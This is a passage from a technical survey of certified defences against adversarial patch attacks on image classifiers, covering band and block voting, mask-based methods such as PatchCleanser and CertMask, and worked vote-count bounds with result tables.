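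Treating the crops as a single long input, like the two noisy copies in the previous section, corrects the formula. An attacker who changes the centre of the picture changes every crop, so with k crops the certified radius must be divided by √k. In the toy case, dividing the uncapped radius of 2.5 by 5 gives the correct 0.5. For 16 crops, dividing by 4 would reduce an average of 2.931 to 0.73, well below ordinary smoothing. Adding the noise once, before cropping, avoids the division, but the crops then share their noise and averaging removes less of it. The reported gains don't show how well that version would perform.

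Joshi and colleagues also state that taking the maximum never gives a smaller radius than ordinary smoothing. Their proof uses the fact that the highest score for the correct class can only rise as crops are added, but a rival class's highest score can rise too. If one crop scores the correct class 0.6 and a rival 0.4, and another scores them 0.1 and 0.9, the rival has the higher maximum, 0.9 to 0.6.

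### Bands and blocks against patches

In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), Levine and Feizi use much smaller parts to limit how many votes a patch can affect. Their main version keeps a vertical band of s columns and replaces all pixels outside it with a "missing" value. It classifies one band starting at each column, with bands wrapping around at the right edge, and the class with the most votes wins.

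A band of width s overlaps a patch of width m if it starts anywhere from s − 1 columns before the patch to the patch's last column, so the patch can affect m + s − 1 bands. Switching one band's vote from the winner to a rival shrinks the lead by two, so the patch can shrink it by at most 2(m + s − 1).

For a 32-column image with m = 5 and s = 4, a patch can change eight votes, so a lead above 16 guarantees the label. With s = 8, it can change 12 votes, so the lead must be above 24. If every band votes for one of two classes, the winner needs at least 25 of the 32 votes when s = 4 and 29 when s = 8. A lead of exactly 16 or 24 is also enough if the rule for breaking ties favours the winner.

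The same votes determine an image's *certified patch size*, the largest m for which the guarantee holds. With s = 4, a lead of 30 votes certifies the prediction against patches up to 11×11.

Wider bands show the network more of the image but let a patch affect more votes. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST with 5×5 patches.

| Band width | Votes a patch can change (of 28) | Lead that suffices | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy |
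|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Above 10 | 93.2% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 6 | Above 12 | 96.8% | 53.2% |
| 4 | 8 | Above 16 | 97.9% | 33.0% |
| 8 | 12 | Above 24 | 98.7% | 11.5% |

In these tests, a band could vote for several classes or for none. Abstaining helps on MNIST because many bands are completely black. Without abstaining, the best certified accuracy was 22.2%.

Square blocks can be used instead of bands. A patch overlaps (m + s − 1)² of the possible s×s blocks, which for m = 5 and s = 4 is 64 of the 1,024 blocks in a 32×32 image. That is 6% of the votes, compared with 25% for bands of the same width, but each block gives the classifier only 16 pixels, compared with 128 for a band. Bands certified more images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

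The system classifies every band, so the certificate has no sampling error, and a CIFAR-10 image takes 32 classifications instead of tens of thousands. It certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 patches, compared with 30.3% for an earlier method based on interval bounds. It certified 13.9% of ImageNet images against 42×42 patches.

### Tighter vote counts

The rule based on the lead assumes that every vote a patch can reach belongs to the winner. Instead, one can check each patch position separately, removing the votes it reaches and giving them all to the strongest rival. Suppose the 32 bands split 23 to 9, a lead of only 14, and the rival's nine votes are spread evenly around the image. Any eight neighbouring bands then include at least two of the rival's votes. The winner keeps at least 17 votes and the rival has at most 15, so the image is safe.

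*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to systems that show users several suggestions, such as product searches by photo. Its method, CostCert, proves that the correct label stays among the k labels with the most votes. With 19-column bands on a 224-column image, a 96-pixel-wide patch can change 114 of the 224 votes, so the attacker can always give another class the most votes. But if the correct class holds 100 of the other 110 votes, the attacker would need at least 190 votes to bring two rivals level with it, so it stays in the top two. For patches of this size, CostCert certified up to 57.3% of images, depending on the dataset and k.

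### The best current patch certificates

Masking defences such as PatchCleanser, described earlier, now certify more images than voting on small parts. They choose masks so that, for any possible patch, at least one hides it completely. If the network gives the correct label under every pair of masks, no patch can change the system's answer. On an attacked image, the mask that hides the patch gives the correct label with any second mask. A wrong label can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of those masks would hide the patch and restore the correct label.

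The table shows results for patches of about 32×32 pixels, or 2% of a 224×224 ImageNet photograph. The VOT and PatchCURE figures come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and the rest from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Approach | Accuracy without a patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original band smoothing | Votes from small parts | 44.4% | 14.0% |
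| VOT with a vision transformer | Votes from small parts | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| PatchCURE | Pairs of masks | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| PatchCleanser with a vision transformer | Pairs of masks | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CertMask with a vision transformer | Single masks | 84.5% | 75.5% |

CertMask has the highest figure, but its published voting rule doesn't guarantee the label. It arranges its masks so that exactly six hide any given patch. If the masked copies disagree, it returns a class that has exactly six votes, or the majority class if no class has six. With the settings in the table, there are 1,176 masks, so an attacker may control the other 1,170 votes. If the attacker leaves one of those votes with the correct class and gives the rest to a single wrong class, the correct class has seven votes instead of six, and the wrong class wins by majority. The highest figure in the table with a sound guarantee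 is therefore PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

Using pairs of masks takes more computation. On traffic signs, the defence in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* classifies 666 masked copies of each image, which is the number needed to apply 36 masks singly and in pairs. Training the network to handle masks reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.6 to 2.4 points.

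These certificates also assume that the test starts from a clean image, but a deployed system may receive an image that already has a patch. If the patch has changed the network's label, PatchCURE can't certify the image, because masking the patch changes the label back and the masked copies disagree. MRCert checks combinations of up to four masks to solve this problem. It certified 35.1% of ImageNet images on which a 16×16 patch had fooled the undefended network. It certified 39.5% of clean images against 32×32 patches, fewer than PatchCURE.

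All these guarantees depend on the assumed size and number of patches. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) points out that artefacts in medical images can be irregular, overlap or appear in several places. In the 32-column example with s = 4, two separate 5×5 patches can change 16 votes, so certification would require a lead of more than 32 votes, which is impossible with only 32 votes in total.

### Why patch size and L2 radius are not comparable

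A patch certificate covers changes of any magnitude inside one small square, while an L2 certificate covers changes anywhere in the image if their L2 norm is within a set limit. Neither guarantee implies the other at the sizes that current methods certify.

A 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 75 colour values. Changing them all from 0 to 1 has an L2 length of 8.7, far beyond the radii of 0.25 to 2.0 in the dual smoothing tests. Brightening the whole image by one level out of 256 has an L2 length of only 0.22, but no patch certificate covers it because it changes every band.

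On the toy image, a sticker over the top row flips the row-sum classifier's label, even though the classifier's L2 safe radius is 0.5. The earlier network changes its answer only when pixels 1 and 3 both change slightly, so no one-pixel patch can flip its label, but its L2 safe radius is only 0.014.

Levine and Feizi tested their CIFAR-10 band classifier against small L∞ changes to the whole image, for which it has no guarantee. It was somewhat less accurate under this attack than an undefended network, even though it was much more robust to patches.
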